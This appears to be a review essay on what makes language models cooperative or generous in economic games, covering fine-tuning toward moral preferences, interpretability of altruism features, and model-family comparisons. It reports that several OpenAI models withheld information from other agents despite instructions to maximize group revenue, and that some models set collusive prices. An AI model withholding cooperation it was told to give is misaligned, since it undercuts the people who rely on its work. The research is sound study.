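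A simple version of the second player gives weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice, and weight 1 − κ to its actual payoff. Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Against a partner who refuses, helping is worth

−1(1 − κ) + 2κ = 3κ − 1,

and refusing is worth 0. Against a partner who helps, helping is worth 2 and refusing is worth 3(1 − κ). In both cases helping is better if κ is above one third. This player therefore doesn't need to expect anything in return, but it will refuse if its moral concern is too weak for the stakes.

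A small set of artificial examples was enough to produce lasting differences between the two copies that carried over to new situations. When asked about self-driving cars, both copies approved of cars that save the most lives. The selfish copy became less willing to buy one when a family member would be at risk as a passenger, while the moral copy's answers stayed the same.

Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms. Cooperation between the firms means collusion, which hurts customers. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set prices close to those of a monopoly, the selfish copy set lower prices, and the moral copy set the lowest. Under a prompt that emphasized competition, the selfish copy charged the competitive price and the moral copy charged well below it.

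The moral copy's low prices are surprising. If both firms always charge the same price, they earn the most at the monopoly price, so a *homo moralis* that considers only the firms' profits should charge more than a selfish player. The training may have taught the model a broader idea of fairness that includes customers. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change how a model treats others, but the change may not match the preference researchers meant to instill.

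It also can't show where existing differences came from. A developer could make a model more cooperative through post-training, but that doesn't mean Anthropic did so, or that OpenAI made its small models less cooperative that way.

### Where does generosity come from inside a model?

Studies of a model's internal activity can show what produces a generous choice. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B in the dictator game. The model gave away 46% of its money with no persona, 49% when described as generous and 22% when described as selfish. The selfish description therefore accounts for 24 of the 27 points between the two personas.

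The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some with recognizable meanings. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. Then they ran the generous prompt with some of those features set to their values from the selfish prompt.

The features that most affected giving are also active in multistep reasoning tasks. Replacing 328 of these lowered giving by 10 points, compared with 1 point for features linked to quick associations and 0.6 points for a random set. Most fairness-related features also belonged to this reasoning group. So reasoning doesn't simply suppress generosity in this model, although the phrase "calculated greed" might suggest that it does.

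Zhang and colleagues then combined the features into a single adjustment that pushed the model towards generosity or selfishness without any persona. The adjustment also worked in other games. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16% of its money, but it invested 43% when pushed towards generosity and 3% when pushed towards selfishness. The adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model choose larger numbers.

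These features cause generous choices, but they could have formed during pretraining or post-training. Running the same test on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B would help show which.

### Could pretraining be the source?

Some cooperation may instead come from what a model learns in pretraining, such as the associations of particular words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four post-trained models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When asked only for an action, Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated every time, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected. The three larger models' cooperation rates fell to roughly 0–22% when they reasoned step by step before answering, and to roughly 42–67% when they reasoned in a private scratchpad, with large differences between runs in the scratchpad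 condition.

The researchers then estimated what Llama 3 8B would have answered if its processing had stopped after each of its 32 layers. Defection was the more likely answer in the early and middle layers. Near the end, the probability of cooperating jumped to 95%, before the last layer cut it to 39%. Llama 3 70B showed a similar late rise, but its last layer cut the probability only to 82%. The smaller model therefore had a strong tendency to cooperate just before its last layer reversed it.

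That pull depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". With neutral labels, both the internal pattern and the larger models' constant cooperation disappeared. A model could easily learn from ordinary text that "cooperate" expresses approval and "defect" disapproval. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran these experiments on post-trained models, so the results don't show whether the effect arose in pretraining or later.

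Wherever it came from, the effect can't explain Claude's lead in Affonso's games, because they used neutral letters. It matters more in experiments that print the two words in the prompt, where a family could look cooperative because it responds more strongly to one of them.

*M-CARE* (2026) offers only weak evidence that cooperation comes from pretraining. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, cooperated in every round of ten matches, as Claude Sonnet did, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 71% of the time. The paper concludes that cooperation doesn't come only from training on human feedback. But developers post-train small models too, and the paper calls for comparing versions before and after that training.

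### Is it capability?

Larger models cooperated more within some families, including Claude in Affonso's games and Llama in the named prisoner's dilemma. A weak model might also defect because it can't follow the game. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate unwillingness from incompetence by removing the dilemma.

Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by other agents. Sharing carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and all agents were instructed to maximize the group's total revenue. The researchers then automated either the requests, so that agents mainly had to share what they held, or the sharing, so that they only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a proportion of the number achieved with perfect play.

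| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The four OpenAI models did worst when requests were automated. If the developer made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of this result. Reasoning alone can't explain it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are also reasoning models and did better. A lack of competence can't explain the poor results of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini either, because they did very well once the system shared information for them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

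But a fixed unwillingness to share can't explain o3-mini's results. In normal play, it answered 95% of requests, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did, and completed half the possible tasks. Automating the requests should have helped it, but its score fell to 17%. It may have struggled with the volume, because the system sent requests in every round to every agent that held a missing piece. There is better evidence that GPT-5 Mini withheld information, because its score also fell when requests were automated and it had answered only 45% of requests in normal play.

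Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.16) between performance in normal play and general capability, as measured by people's ratings in Chatbot Arena. Capability is not enough to make a model cooperate. The clearest example is o3, which is more capable than o3-mini but completed a third as many tasks. Capability could still often help, since with only eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

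A small reward for sharing improved the performance of models that had withheld information. Explicit instructions about when to ask, share and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled with the task. If such small changes to incentives or instructions can restore cooperation, the original failure is weak evidence of a deep-seated disposition.

### Hidden instructions

Companies can also add instructions that users never see. Affonso used no system prompt and accessed the Claude and GPT models through their developers' own services, but most of the Gemini models and all the open ones through an intermediary, OpenRouter. An outsider can't check whether a service added text or changed a setting. Such changes are unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Nano, which Affonso accessed through the same service, but they could affect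 comparisons between developers.

Researchers can avoid the problem by running open models on their own computers, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did. For Claude, GPT and Gemini, only the developers can run the decisive test, which is to have the pretrained version of each model and the version from every later stage of training play the same games.
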